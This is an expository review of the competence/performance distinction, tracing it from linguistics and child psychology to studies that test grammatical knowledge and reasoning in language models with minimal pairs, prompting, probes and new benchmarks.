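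Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012) replied in *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments* that nobody had shown that these memory tests predict how people rate difficult but grammatical sentences. They had tried another common measure, reading span, and found that it predicted ratings of moderately difficult sentences but not of extremely difficult ones. Presumably the hardest sentences are too hard for everybody, so a better memory makes no difference.

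Their second reply, *Misapplying working-memory tests*, applied the method to centre-embedding. Sprouse himself had found in 2009 that people with lower memory scores gave higher ratings to sentences with multiple centre-embeddings. By the reasoning of the 2012 study, that would be evidence that the grammar forbids these sentences, which neither side believes.

This answer is effective, because the lack of a correlation counts against a memory explanation only if the tests would find a correlation where memory is the cause, and in the standard example they didn't. But Hofmeister and his colleagues add that the scarce resource may not be memory at all. That makes their theory harder to test, since researchers can't easily give people more of a resource that the theory doesn't identify. Their reading experiments partly make up for this, because the results could have contradicted the theory.

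Liu, Winckel and colleagues, in *Structural, Functional, and Processing Perspectives on Linguistic Island Effects* (2022), suggest that a constraint of syntax or meaning is the best explanation for only one class of islands, those involving coordination (phrases joined by words such as "and"). They speculate that discourse, frequency and memory explain the rest. Cuneo and Goldberg, in *The discourse functions of grammatical constructions explain an enduring syntactic puzzle* (2023), tested the discourse explanation with 144 basic sentences of ten types. A question puts what it asks about in the foreground, so it should sound odd if it asks about something in a part of the sentence that the speaker treats as background. People's ratings correlated strongly with two separate measures of how far a part was in the background. Goldberg's 2026 talk, *When the functions of constructions clash*,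 extends the discourse explanation to joined verb phrases, a kind of coordination.

If Cuneo and Goldberg are right, both sides of the original dispute were wrong. Speakers have to know what a construction is for, so its function isn't an outside limit like memory, but it isn't a rule of sentence structure either. It is closer to what Hymes wanted to include in competence. Grammarians can still fairly demand that any such account explain island effects. Schütze, Sprouse and Caponigro (2015) insist that every theory of language learning has to do this, whatever it says about the source of those effects.

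### Removing the demands of a test

Child psychologists turned the distinction into a method. When a child fails a test, the researcher asks what the test requires besides the ability in question (an "auxiliary task demand"), removes that requirement and tests again. In the 1930s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about eight months old don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it, and concluded that they did not yet understand that hidden objects continue to exist. But to search for the toy, a baby also has to plan and carry out a reach.

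In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman removed that demand by measuring only how long babies looked. They showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then the researchers put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it kept going through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests they expected the hidden box to block the screen.

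A simpler explanation is that babies like to watch a screen that moves further. The researchers controlled for this by placing the box beside the screen, where it could not block the screen's path, and the results supported their interpretation. But critics who ran their own versions of the experiment concluded that a preference for the longer movement was enough to explain the result. The dispute illustrates the main risk of the method, which is that making a test easier for children who have the knowledge may also allow children who don't have it to pass.

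The same problem arises in research on false beliefs. In the standard task, a child watches a story in which, say, Sam puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Sam will look when he comes back. Most three-year-olds say the drawer, where the chocolate really is, and children usually begin to answer correctly at about four. Some psychologists inferred that children acquire the concept of belief around that age. Others held that younger children already have the concept but fail because the task also requires them to follow the story, hold back the answer that their own knowledge suggests, and choose a reply.

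Researchers reduced these demands in several ways. Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie asked where the character would look *first*, and many more three-year-olds answered correctly. Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Baillargeon had the object taken away to an unknown place, so that the child did not know its true location and could not blurt it out, and gave practice in answering "where" questions. Children of two and a half then tended to succeed. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon dropped the question and found that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached for a toy where she had no reason to think it was. Other laboratories have since failed to repeat some of the infant findings, so the evidence from infants is the least secure.

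Helming, Strickland and Jacob (2014) suggest in *Making sense of early false-belief understanding* that an ordinary question is hard for a three-year-old because the child has to make sense of two people at once, the character who acts on a mistake and the experimenter who asks about it. Westra (2016) points out in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* that social and linguistic factors affect when children pass, which is hard to explain if the only obstacle is self-control. He thinks that children with more experience of talk about beliefs are more likely to see what the experimenter wants to know.

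Success at four is open to doubt too. If Sam stays in the room and watches his mother move the chocolate, his belief is true, and three-year-olds correctly say where he will look. But from the age of four, when children begin to pass the false-belief task, many get this true-belief version wrong. Some psychologists concluded that the older children had never understood belief and were using a simple rule that happens to work when the belief is false. For example, a child might assume that anyone who didn't put the chocolate in the drawer will go to the wrong place.

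Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart and Older Children Look so Dumb*, examined this in seven experiments with children aged four to seven. They suspected that the true-belief question was conversationally confusing, perhaps because an adult who asks something so obvious seems to want a different answer. When they changed those features of the task, the difficulty disappeared in some versions. A child who had only the rule of thumb should have kept failing, so this is good evidence that the earlier successes were real. It is also a better use of the method than making a test easier, because the two explanations predicted different results.

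The result leaves open whether three-year-olds have the concept. Hannes Rakoczy argues that they don't, at least not in full, because children start to pass a range of tasks at about the same time. The tasks look different, but all require a child to think about how someone else represents the world. If each task had its own obstacles, one would expect children to pass the tasks at different ages. But children could also start to pass them all together by overcoming a single shared obstacle, and Rakoczy himself notes that the change is closely linked to the development of general mental and linguistic abilities.

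### When a limit shapes what a child learns

That link may have another explanation, which is a problem for the whole method. Researchers who remove a demand usually assume that it only hid the child's knowledge. *Competence and performance revised* (2025), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that some performance factors help to build that knowledge. Its example is the ability to work out what other people mean. A child who often misreads people may fail a test by misunderstanding the experimenter's question, but also learns less from conversations, which are one of the main places to learn about other people's beliefs.

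The paper calls a factor synchronic if it only affects whether competence shows at a particular time, and diachronic if it affects the competence that develops over time. Tiredness during a test is a synchronic factor. Attention could be either, since it affects both how the child answers today's question and what the child learns over the next year. In principle, if an obstacle is purely synchronic, the child should do as well as anyone else as soon as a researcher removes it. If it has also slowed the child's learning, some of the deficit should remain and shrink only with experience.

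The counting example doesn't show this, because the device's rules are fixed before anyone asks how large its counter is. A device that had to learn the rules from examples, and could count only to 1, would never get past *ab* and might never discover that the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s have to match. If it hadn't discovered this, a larger counter added later would not by itself supply the rule. So a limit can be external to what a system knows now and still be the reason it doesn't know more. The objection doesn't make the distinction useless, but "the child would have succeeded without this limit" can mean either that the child would do better today if the limit were removed, or that the child would have learned more if the limit had never been there.

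### How the two distinctions differ

Maximum and typical performance both describe results, while competence is knowledge that helps to explain results under any conditions. A person's best result can fall short of their competence. For example, someone who tries as hard as possible to understand the sentence about the boy and the host gives a maximum performance, but may still get it wrong despite knowing all the grammar it requires.

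The two distinctions also exclude different things. Maximum conditions, such as the cashiers' short test, are meant to remove only differences in motivation, and a tester can create them. Typical performance excludes even less, since it averages over good and bad days. Chomsky's idealisation removes memory limits, slips and lapses of attention, but only in theory, because nobody can test an ideal speaker-listener. A researcher can at most lift one limit at a time, for example by providing a pencil or asking a simpler question.

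This affects what evidence could show that a claim is false. If someone says that a cashier can scan at most 12 items a minute, a single test in which she scans 15 refutes it. If someone says that she can reach 20, repeated failures despite her best efforts are strong evidence against it. A claim about competence can survive many such failures, because it may predict them. When English speakers can't follow a centre-embedded sentence, they fail just as the memory explanation predicts. To refute the claim, a researcher would have to remove the limit that supposedly explains the failure and find that it persists, as it does when the lookup table gets seven more rows. A defender may then blame some other limit, but has to say what removing that one would change.

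## Grammatical knowledge in language models, 2016 to 2026

A machine, like a three-year-old, can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) therefore proposed treating machines as psychologists already treat infants and chimpanzees, by asking whether each failure shows a lack of competence or only an obstacle to performance.

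Firestone, a psychologist, wrote mainly about neural networks that recognise images. These networks can label ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do, but some of their errors look bizarre, such as mistaking an overturned school bus on a wintry road for a snowplough. Several researchers had inferred from such errors that networks process images in a fundamentally different way from people. Firestone thought this inference was premature, because two systems with similar competence may behave differently if they work under different limits.

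### Three rules for a fair comparison

One of Firestone's rules is to place human limits on the machine. Researchers can make a network mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no change. The network receives the exact numbers in the image file, whereas a person looks at a screen through an eye that is sharp only in the centre. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. Alterations that made these networks call a cat a dog had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who briefly saw the altered picture also called it a dog.

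Researchers can also do the reverse and place the machine's limits on people. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. They have to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer that the pattern looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose between labels from such a list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. This modest result leaves room for many disagreements, but it makes the networks' answers look less strange.

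Firestone recommends giving people and networks different versions of a task when equal conditions would be unfair, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph, but that their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that people, unlike networks, rely on discrete features. But the patches had been selected through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply, although they still relied on different patches from people.

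Firestone gives an example of a difference between people and networks that remained, in answer to the possible objection that a researcher who is free to keep adjusting the task will eventually find a similarity. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. None of the three rules explains this difference away, because imposing human limits on the networks could hardly help them, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the shapes obviously favoured people, since ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. Firestone concluded that these networks lacked the ability, but noted that a different design could solve such problems by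 inefficient brute force.

Another of Firestone's examples fits the distinction less well. Many networks classify images by texture rather than shape, so they label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the object, and those networks labeled it a cat. Firestone counts this as a case of matching the task to the machine, but the researchers changed what the networks learned rather than how they were tested. The result shows that a network can learn to use shape, but not whether the original networks had any knowledge of shape that they weren't using.

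### Minimal pairs

The search for linguistic competence in neural networks had begun a few years earlier, with a simple test. "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one feature and only the first is grammatical. The pair is tricky because a system that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would get it wrong.

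In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg used agreement of this kind to test LSTMs, an older type of network than the one in today's language models. Tests with minimal pairs require no questions and no answers. Multiplying the probabilities that a language model gives to successive words yields the probability of the whole sentence. Because such products are tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. For a sentence *s* with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on,

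log P(*s*) = Σₙ log P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

and the model passes if

log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" 0.01 after "The keys to the cabinet". The earlier words contribute the same amount to both sentences' total log probabilities, so the grammatical sentence is ahead by log 3, or about 1.1, and stays ahead unless the words after the verb reverse that lead. It doesn't matter that both probabilities are low or that some other word is more likely than either.

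Linzen and his colleagues found that LSTMs trained specifically on agreement made very few errors overall. Errors were more common when a nearby noun differed in number from the subject, and much more common in networks that had only learned to predict the next word. Later collections of minimal pairs cover far more grammar. BLiMP, which most of the later studies use, has 67,000 English pairs on 12 kinds of phenomenon, including island effects, which linguists had argued over for decades.

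### Nested sentences, with and without practice

Agreement is harder when one clause sits inside another, as in the centre-embedded sentences whose difficulty Chomsky attributed to limited memory. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old". The models did almost perfectly when the inner subject ("the man") was close to its verb. Adding three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", pushed the models below chance. Lakretz and his colleagues concluded that the models' handling of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

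Andrew Lampinen noticed that the comparison was unequal because the human participants had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt, with much less guidance than the people had received, they outperformed the human results, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

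The prompt probably worked more like practice trials, which show people what kind of task to expect, than like lessons in what the test was supposed to measure. Its benefit did not depend on the particular structures or vocabulary it contained, and a few sentences can hardly teach agreement to a system that lacks it. Lampinen's result is thus good evidence that the earlier failures did not reflect missing grammar, though models and people may still process nested sentences quite differently.

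### Probabilities as competence, answers as performance

Once people could ask a model about grammar, asking became more convenient than testing with minimal pairs. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods. They could measure the probabilities a model gave "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they could quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word was most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities either way.

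They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family, with between 80 million and 3 billion weights, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. There were four tasks:

| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a text | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose the more plausible last word ("The archer released the *arrow*/*interview*") | 395 pairs |
| Judge whether a single sentence is good English | 735 minimal pairs, one sentence at a time |
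| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs, both sentences together |

For each task, Hu and Levy compared the direct method with three ways of asking the model. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. When models scored above chance on the questions, they scored higher still if the prompt showed both sentences of a pair instead of one. In general, the less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements.

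Hu and Levy suggested that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, a model's competence is most naturally the information in its probabilities for sentences, and its performance is its behaviour when prompted. To answer a prompt correctly, a model must work out what the question means and how to reply, as well as have the grammar, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the grammar. Psychologists make the same argument about three-year-olds, using infants' looking times as the direct measurement instead of sentence probabilities.

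But a result in the same paper counts against the proposal. When Hu and Levy tested one of the GPT-3.5 models on minimal pairs in Mandarin, it got 60% right by direct measurement and 80% when asked to choose between the two sentences. If the probabilities are the model's competence, it performed better than its competence should allow. Hu and Levy's explanation is that a model optimised for English may need some Chinese input before it can score a Chinese sentence properly. That is plausible, but it means that direct measurement, like other tests, has auxiliary task demands.

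Roni Katzir, a linguist, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argues that their behaviour "directly reflects their competence". Hu and Levy take his reason to be that the weights and the preceding text completely determine a model's probabilities, and that the model always computes them in full. On this view, more time can help a person who misreads a sentence but can't help a model. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct errors when a prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning. Written reasoning answers the claim about time, since it gives a model more computation without giving it the answer. Examples are weaker evidence, because a model can also learn something new from them.

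### Demanding tests and small models

If a prompted question imposes demands of its own, they should affect the weakest models most, just as a confusing question is harder for a three-year-old than for a ten-year-old. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested this prediction on 13 openly available base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Base models are trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions.

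In two tasks, Hu and Frank compared having a model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. One task was to continue a pattern in a grid of digits. The other was to solve trick problems, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In two more tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and picking the grammatical sentence from a minimal pair, they compared asking the model a question in words with measuring its probabilities directly.

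They measured the gap between the easier and the harder method in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion correct. For word prediction they used log probabilities instead. In log odds, for example, a small model that scores 80% by the easier method and 50% by the harder one has a gap of log 4 − log 1, or about 1.4. A large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of log 9 − log 4, or about 0.8.

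Larger models had a smaller gap on the digit patterns (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, less clearly, grammar (*p* = 0.046). Here *p* now means the chance of so strong a pattern if size made no difference to the gap. The trend on the trick problems was not statistically significant. The Pythia models were an exception on several tasks, and on grammar they barely beat chance at any size when asked in words. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-weight model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. Its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods.

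The trick problems illustrate the risk of reducing demands. The test compared only the correct answer with the tempting one. Small models slightly favoured the correct answer of these two, but they favoured various other wrong answers much more strongly. A small model could therefore get credit for avoiding the tempting answer when it was never likely to give that answer. Similarly, a baby may watch the impossible event longer only because the screen moves further. Hu and Frank say that a less demanding test should be a purer measure of the ability and not just an easier one. But they admit that their idea of a demand is informal, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell whether a test is purer or just easier.

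### A dispute over single sentences

The outcome of a dispute in the journal *PNAS* depended on the choice of method. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, repeating every question ten times. The answers varied across repetitions, and far too many were yes. Such a bias alone can produce poor results. A model that answered yes 80% of the time, whatever the sentence, would be right about 80% of the grammatical sentences and 20% of the ungrammatical ones, or 50% overall if there were equal numbers of each. Dentella and her colleagues concluded that the models did far worse than people, who had done well on the same sentences.

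Jennifer Hu and four colleagues, including Levy, replied in 2024. They rebuilt the materials as minimal pairs and compared probabilities, a method that a bias towards "yes" can't affect. Models were highly accurate on this test, and the sizes of the differences in probability resembled the finer variations in human judgements. The reply weakens the argument that the models' answers show a lack of grammar. But people had judged the sentences one at a time, and Leivada and her colleagues objected that a model that needs a comparison already differs from a person. They argued that if probability measures grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

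Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such threshold need exist. They treat a sentence *s* as the expression of a message *m*, with or without a grammatical error. Its probability is then a sum over the possible messages and over *g*, which is 1 if the speaker followed the grammar and 0 if not:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

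Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and any of *K* errors is equally likely. The correct sentence for a message has a probability of about P(*m*)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about P(*m*)(1 − ε)ε/*K*. The ratio of the first to the second is *K*/ε. The probability of the message cancels out, so a comparison within a minimal pair depends only on the error.

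With ε = 0.01 and *K* = 10, for example, the correct version of a message is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But one message can easily be 10,000 times as probable as another, so its faulty version is still ten times as probable as the correct version of the rarer message. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

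Two English models, tested on several collections, chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs. On unpaired sentences, the best separation Hu and colleagues achieved was 0.75, where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect. This means a random grammatical sentence had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a random ungrammatical one, which isn't dramatically lower than 80%. The 0.75 comes from the best of five scoring methods, some of which correct for length or rare words.

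The theory therefore justifies using minimal pairs but limits what they can establish. If a model passes, its probabilities reflect the rule being tested, but it may or may not have anything corresponding to a person's recognition that a single sentence is wrong.

### Reading grammar from inside the network

Such a distinction might lie in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to a probability. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from the activations. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) used probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each in a base and a chat version. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the models' answers to prompts scored 56.1%, with direct measurement of probabilities in between. The researchers concluded that activations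 are the best guide to competence and that even direct measurement underestimates it.

They also found that the extra training used to make the chat versions hardly changed the probes' results but improved the models' answers to prompts about grammar. One would expect this if such training mainly helps a model use grammar it already has.

However, the comparison favours the probes. A probe is trained on sentences with the correct labels, while the other two methods use no labelled examples, so some of the 97% may come from the probe's training rather than from the model. To allow for this, He and colleagues trained a second set of probes on random numbers in place of the activations, and lowered the scores wherever those probes beat chance. This corrects for cases where a probe can sort the sentences without any information from the model, but not for cases where it relies on superficial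 information in the activations, such as which words a sentence contains.

Li and Kim (2026) set a harder test in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Their probe subtracts the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, which gives a direction θ. It classifies a new sentence with activations *x* as grammatical if θ·*x* is above zero. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn shortcuts of its own. Suppose each sentence has only two activations, and the averages are (0.4, 0.1) for grammatical sentences and (−0.4, −0.1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (0.8, 0.2), and a sentence at (0.5, −0.3) gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.34, which counts as grammatical.

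Li and Kim trained a probe on examples from linguists' papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 parts of BLiMP, using 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the parts with the smallest model and 94.0% with the best. Success only required beating a probe trained on scrambled labels reliably and by at least five percentage points. Still, the probe judged one sentence at a time with a fixed cut-off, which is close to what Leivada and her colleagues had demanded for tests using probabilities.

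The same experiments bear on Katzir's further complaint that the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. Li and Kim trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that was detecting probability would have learned to give the wrong answers, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. About 56% of the probes worked on other grammatical material, while about 11% worked on properties such as plausibility, so the direction wasn't purely grammatical.

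Li and Kim's probes generally did worse than minimal pairs, so their results do not confirm that activations always reveal more than probabilities. Even when they compared the probe's scores within each pair, the probe was up to 13.4 points behind in small models, though it was up to 6.9 points ahead in large ones. They deliberately used a simple probe and did not search for the best layer, so a more complex probe or a better choice of layer might well raise the scores. In that case, the amount of competence that researchers find depends partly on how they probe.

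A more basic objection is that a probe may decode information that the model never uses. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, concludes that a probe alone gives only an upper bound on the information a model could be using. To show that the model does use the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Several groups have intervened on a network's internal activity to study how it handles subject-verb agreement. Giulianelli and colleagues took sentences on which an LSTM had chosen the wrong verb and adjusted its activations so that a probe came closer to reading the right number (singular or plural), which improved the network's choice of verbs. Lasri and colleagues erased information about number from BERT, a Transformer from 2018, and its agreement got worse. In a small Transformer, Marks and colleagues traced much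 of the agreement behaviour to fewer than 100 components, which detect the subject's number, carry it past the intervening words and raise the probability of the matching verb.

Millière takes such experiments as preliminary evidence that models represent syntax. On the account he adopts, a pattern of activations represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information, and the pattern can sometimes be wrong. The 97% result he and his colleagues reported supports the first condition. The interventions support the other two, but only for a few rules and in fairly small models. Successful interventions are better evidence of competence than a high probe score, because they let researchers predict what a model will do under changed conditions.

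### One test in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, applied four methods to the same 121,305 minimal pairs, which cover agreement in 101 languages. They tested six families of open models, each in a base version and a post-trained version, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Three of the methods compare the probabilities of the two sentences, either on their own or after a line such as "The following is a sentence in German", in English or in the language itself. In the fourth, the model has to say which sentence is correct. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices for the largest models in two of the families, and for all six:

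| Model | Sentences alone | After a line in English | After a line in the language | Asked to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, base | 85.56 | 88.13 | 88.36 | 84.38 |
| Gemma 4, post-trained | 76.09 | 79.77 | 78.06 | 82.33 |
| Llama 3, base | 80.88 | 82.74 | 83.24 | 54.51 |
| Llama 3, post-trained | 79.19 | 81.39 | 82.07 | 57.31 |
| Six families, base | 81.85 | 83.57 | 83.98 | 70.06 |
| Six families, post-trained | 78.32 | 80.13 | 80.61 | 69.60 |

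The base version of Google's Gemma 4 had the highest score, 88.36%, when the test sentences were preceded by a line in the same language. Chen and Jumelet still compared the probabilities of sentences and didn't ask the model a question. The line indicates which language is coming but doesn't teach agreement, so, like the extra memory in the counting device, it must have helped mostly by letting the model use grammar it already had. In the post-trained models, the line made little difference for languages with plenty of text on the web and helped more with the others. This supports Hu and Levy's guess about Mandarin and confirms that probabilities measured without a prompt can also understate competence.

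Llama 3 fits Hu and Levy's proposal well: its sentence probabilities were good, but its answers were only a little better than guessing. The post-trained Gemma 4 contradicts the proposal. It chose correctly 82.33% of the time when asked, but only 76.09% of the time when judged by sentence probabilities. One possible reason is that Chen and Jumelet tested post-trained models in their usual chat format, where a single sentence without a request may be unusual input. No single method was the best guide to grammatical knowledge for every model.

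After post-training, Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of the pairs and gained only 2.9%, judging by sentence probabilities alone. In one lost pair, the base model favoured "Many details remain to be worked out" and the post-trained model favoured "remains". Chen and Jumelet say that post-training degrades grammatical competence. But when they asked Gemma 4 to choose the grammatical sentence, its score fell only from 84.38% to 82.33%. Much of the apparent loss may therefore be a change in how the model's probabilities reflect its grammatical knowledge. That would agree with He and colleagues' finding that such training leaves the activations largely unchanged. The lost pairs were mostly ones on which the base model's preference was already weak.

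The averages also hide large differences between languages. Given sentences alone, the base Gemma 4 scored 98.86% in the seven languages with the most text on the web and 68.61% in the 36 with the least, where guessing would give 50%. Better prompts closed only a small part of the gap, so the model probably does lack the grammar of many of these 36 languages.

### Whether a language model can be a theory of human competence

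Some linguists consider this research irrelevant to their subject. Chomsky told Millière that linguists can in principle learn nothing from language models about language or how people acquire it. This objection differs from Katzir's denial that models have a competence separate from their behaviour. A model might have its own grammatical competence and still be a poor theory of human competence.

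The philosopher Gabe Dupre gives the more careful argument. Generative linguists, following Chomsky, believe that a wide gap separates what people know from what they say. If they are right, there is little reason to expect a language model, which learns to reproduce what people say, to arrive at the rules behind what they say. Even if researchers worked out exactly how a model handles agreement, they could not infer that people handle it the same way. Dupre allows that a model could happen to learn humanlike rules, and that experiments with models may bear indirectly on which theories are plausible.

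Millière points out that the argument depends on its first premise, which many linguists reject. If usage-based linguists such as Tomasello are right, a system that learns from what people say could be informative about human competence. He adds that language models could also weaken the case for a wide gap between competence and performance. Linguists who believe in this gap do so partly because they think nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone. If a language model with no built-in grammar does learn one, that reason becomes weaker.

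The second reply needs care because the largest models train on far more text than any child hears. Their success shows that a grammar can be learned from text, but not that a child could learn it from the experience children have. Millière therefore sees more promise in experiments that control the content and amount of a model's training data. The largest models aren't obviously good theories of performance either. Unlike people, they hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, and Shain and colleagues found that the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted people's reading times better than the much larger GPT-3.

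Dupre's argument does not affect the claim that models have their own competence. Millière doubts that a badly chosen test or a poor sampling method is quite what Chomsky meant by a limit on performance, since both are outside the system. He finds a closer parallel in failures that arise inside a model, either because it has represented a feature such as number wrongly in a particular case or because several of its mechanisms compete to determine the output. He and Charles Rathkopf have built this idea into a broader classification. The LSTM that chose better verbs after Giulianelli and colleagues corrected its activations is an example of an internal failure, because it already had working machinery for agreement but had applied it to the wrong number.

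## Disputes over reasoning in language models, 2019 to 2026

Tests of reasoning are harder to interpret than minimal pairs, because a model may reach the right answer in several ways, some of which need no reasoning, and may go wrong in many. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes two camps close to stalemate. Optimists credit a model with an ability because it succeeds at the task. Pessimists think models only look up memorised patterns, so no amount of success persuades them.

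### Right answers from overlapping words

The pessimists were right about BERT on at least one well-known test of inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on a standard collection of nearly 400,000 such pairs. BERT then correctly judged 84% of new pairs from the same collection.

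"The judge was paid by the actor", for example, implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. This shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of the training pairs it applied to and the wrong answer for 261, so a system that learned it would have been right about 89% of the time on those pairs.

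McCoy and colleagues wrote a new test in which the shortcut fails for half of the sentence pairs. For instance, "The doctor saw the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT got every such swap wrong, though guessing would have been right half the time, and it was almost always right where the shortcut worked. Online workers got 76% of the test right, but they did about equally well on both halves, so the shortcut can't explain their mistakes.

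BERT had some of the knowledge it needed for inference. Yoav Goldberg had found that it was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling the subject of a sentence from the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training pairs did not make clear how to use this information for inference. Yetman compares this to someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost. BERT had some competence in grammar but not in inference, and its 84% score could not have shown this.

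### Answers from memory

A test may also have appeared in a model's training data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility for causal graphs, diagrams of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Several earlier studies had reported that language models, even without any data, could draw such graphs better than statistical methods. Most of those studies used a public collection that dates from the 1990s.

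The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the name of a dataset and asked it to fill in the rest. For Cancer and Earthquake, it listed every variable and arrow in the datasets' causal graphs. It could hardly have worked out from causal reasoning alone which variables someone had chosen decades earlier, so it must have memorised the graphs. In another test, the researchers also supplied the variables, and GPT-4 drew every arrow correctly for three datasets. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because someone who understood the variables could work out many of the arrows.

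To see how much memory had helped the models, Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs that scientists had published after the models' training data ended. They scored the results with F1, which is twice the number of correct arrows divided by the total number of arrows in the proposed and true graphs. One popular method based on a language model scored 0.93 on an old graph called Asia but only 0.54 on a new one about Alzheimer's disease.

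Some of this drop may reflect disagreement among experts. The Alzheimer's graph contains the arrows that at least two of five experts had drawn, and those experts disagreed a good deal, so a knowledgeable person might also score well below 1. A score of 0.54 on a graph published after the model's training data ended also shows that the model was using more than a memorised diagram. The result still undermines the earlier claim that language models could do without data. When Srivastava and colleagues combined the model's guesses with a statistical method, the score rose to 0.67.

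### Correct definitions and failed applications

A model may pass an exam without understanding the subject, even if it has no shortcut and has not seen the answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that an exam can test people with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write bad ones. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands the concept, but it is good evidence that a model does only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. The researchers named this false appearance of understanding after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

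"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote a verse that did not rhyme. When asked about the verse, it said the words did not rhyme.

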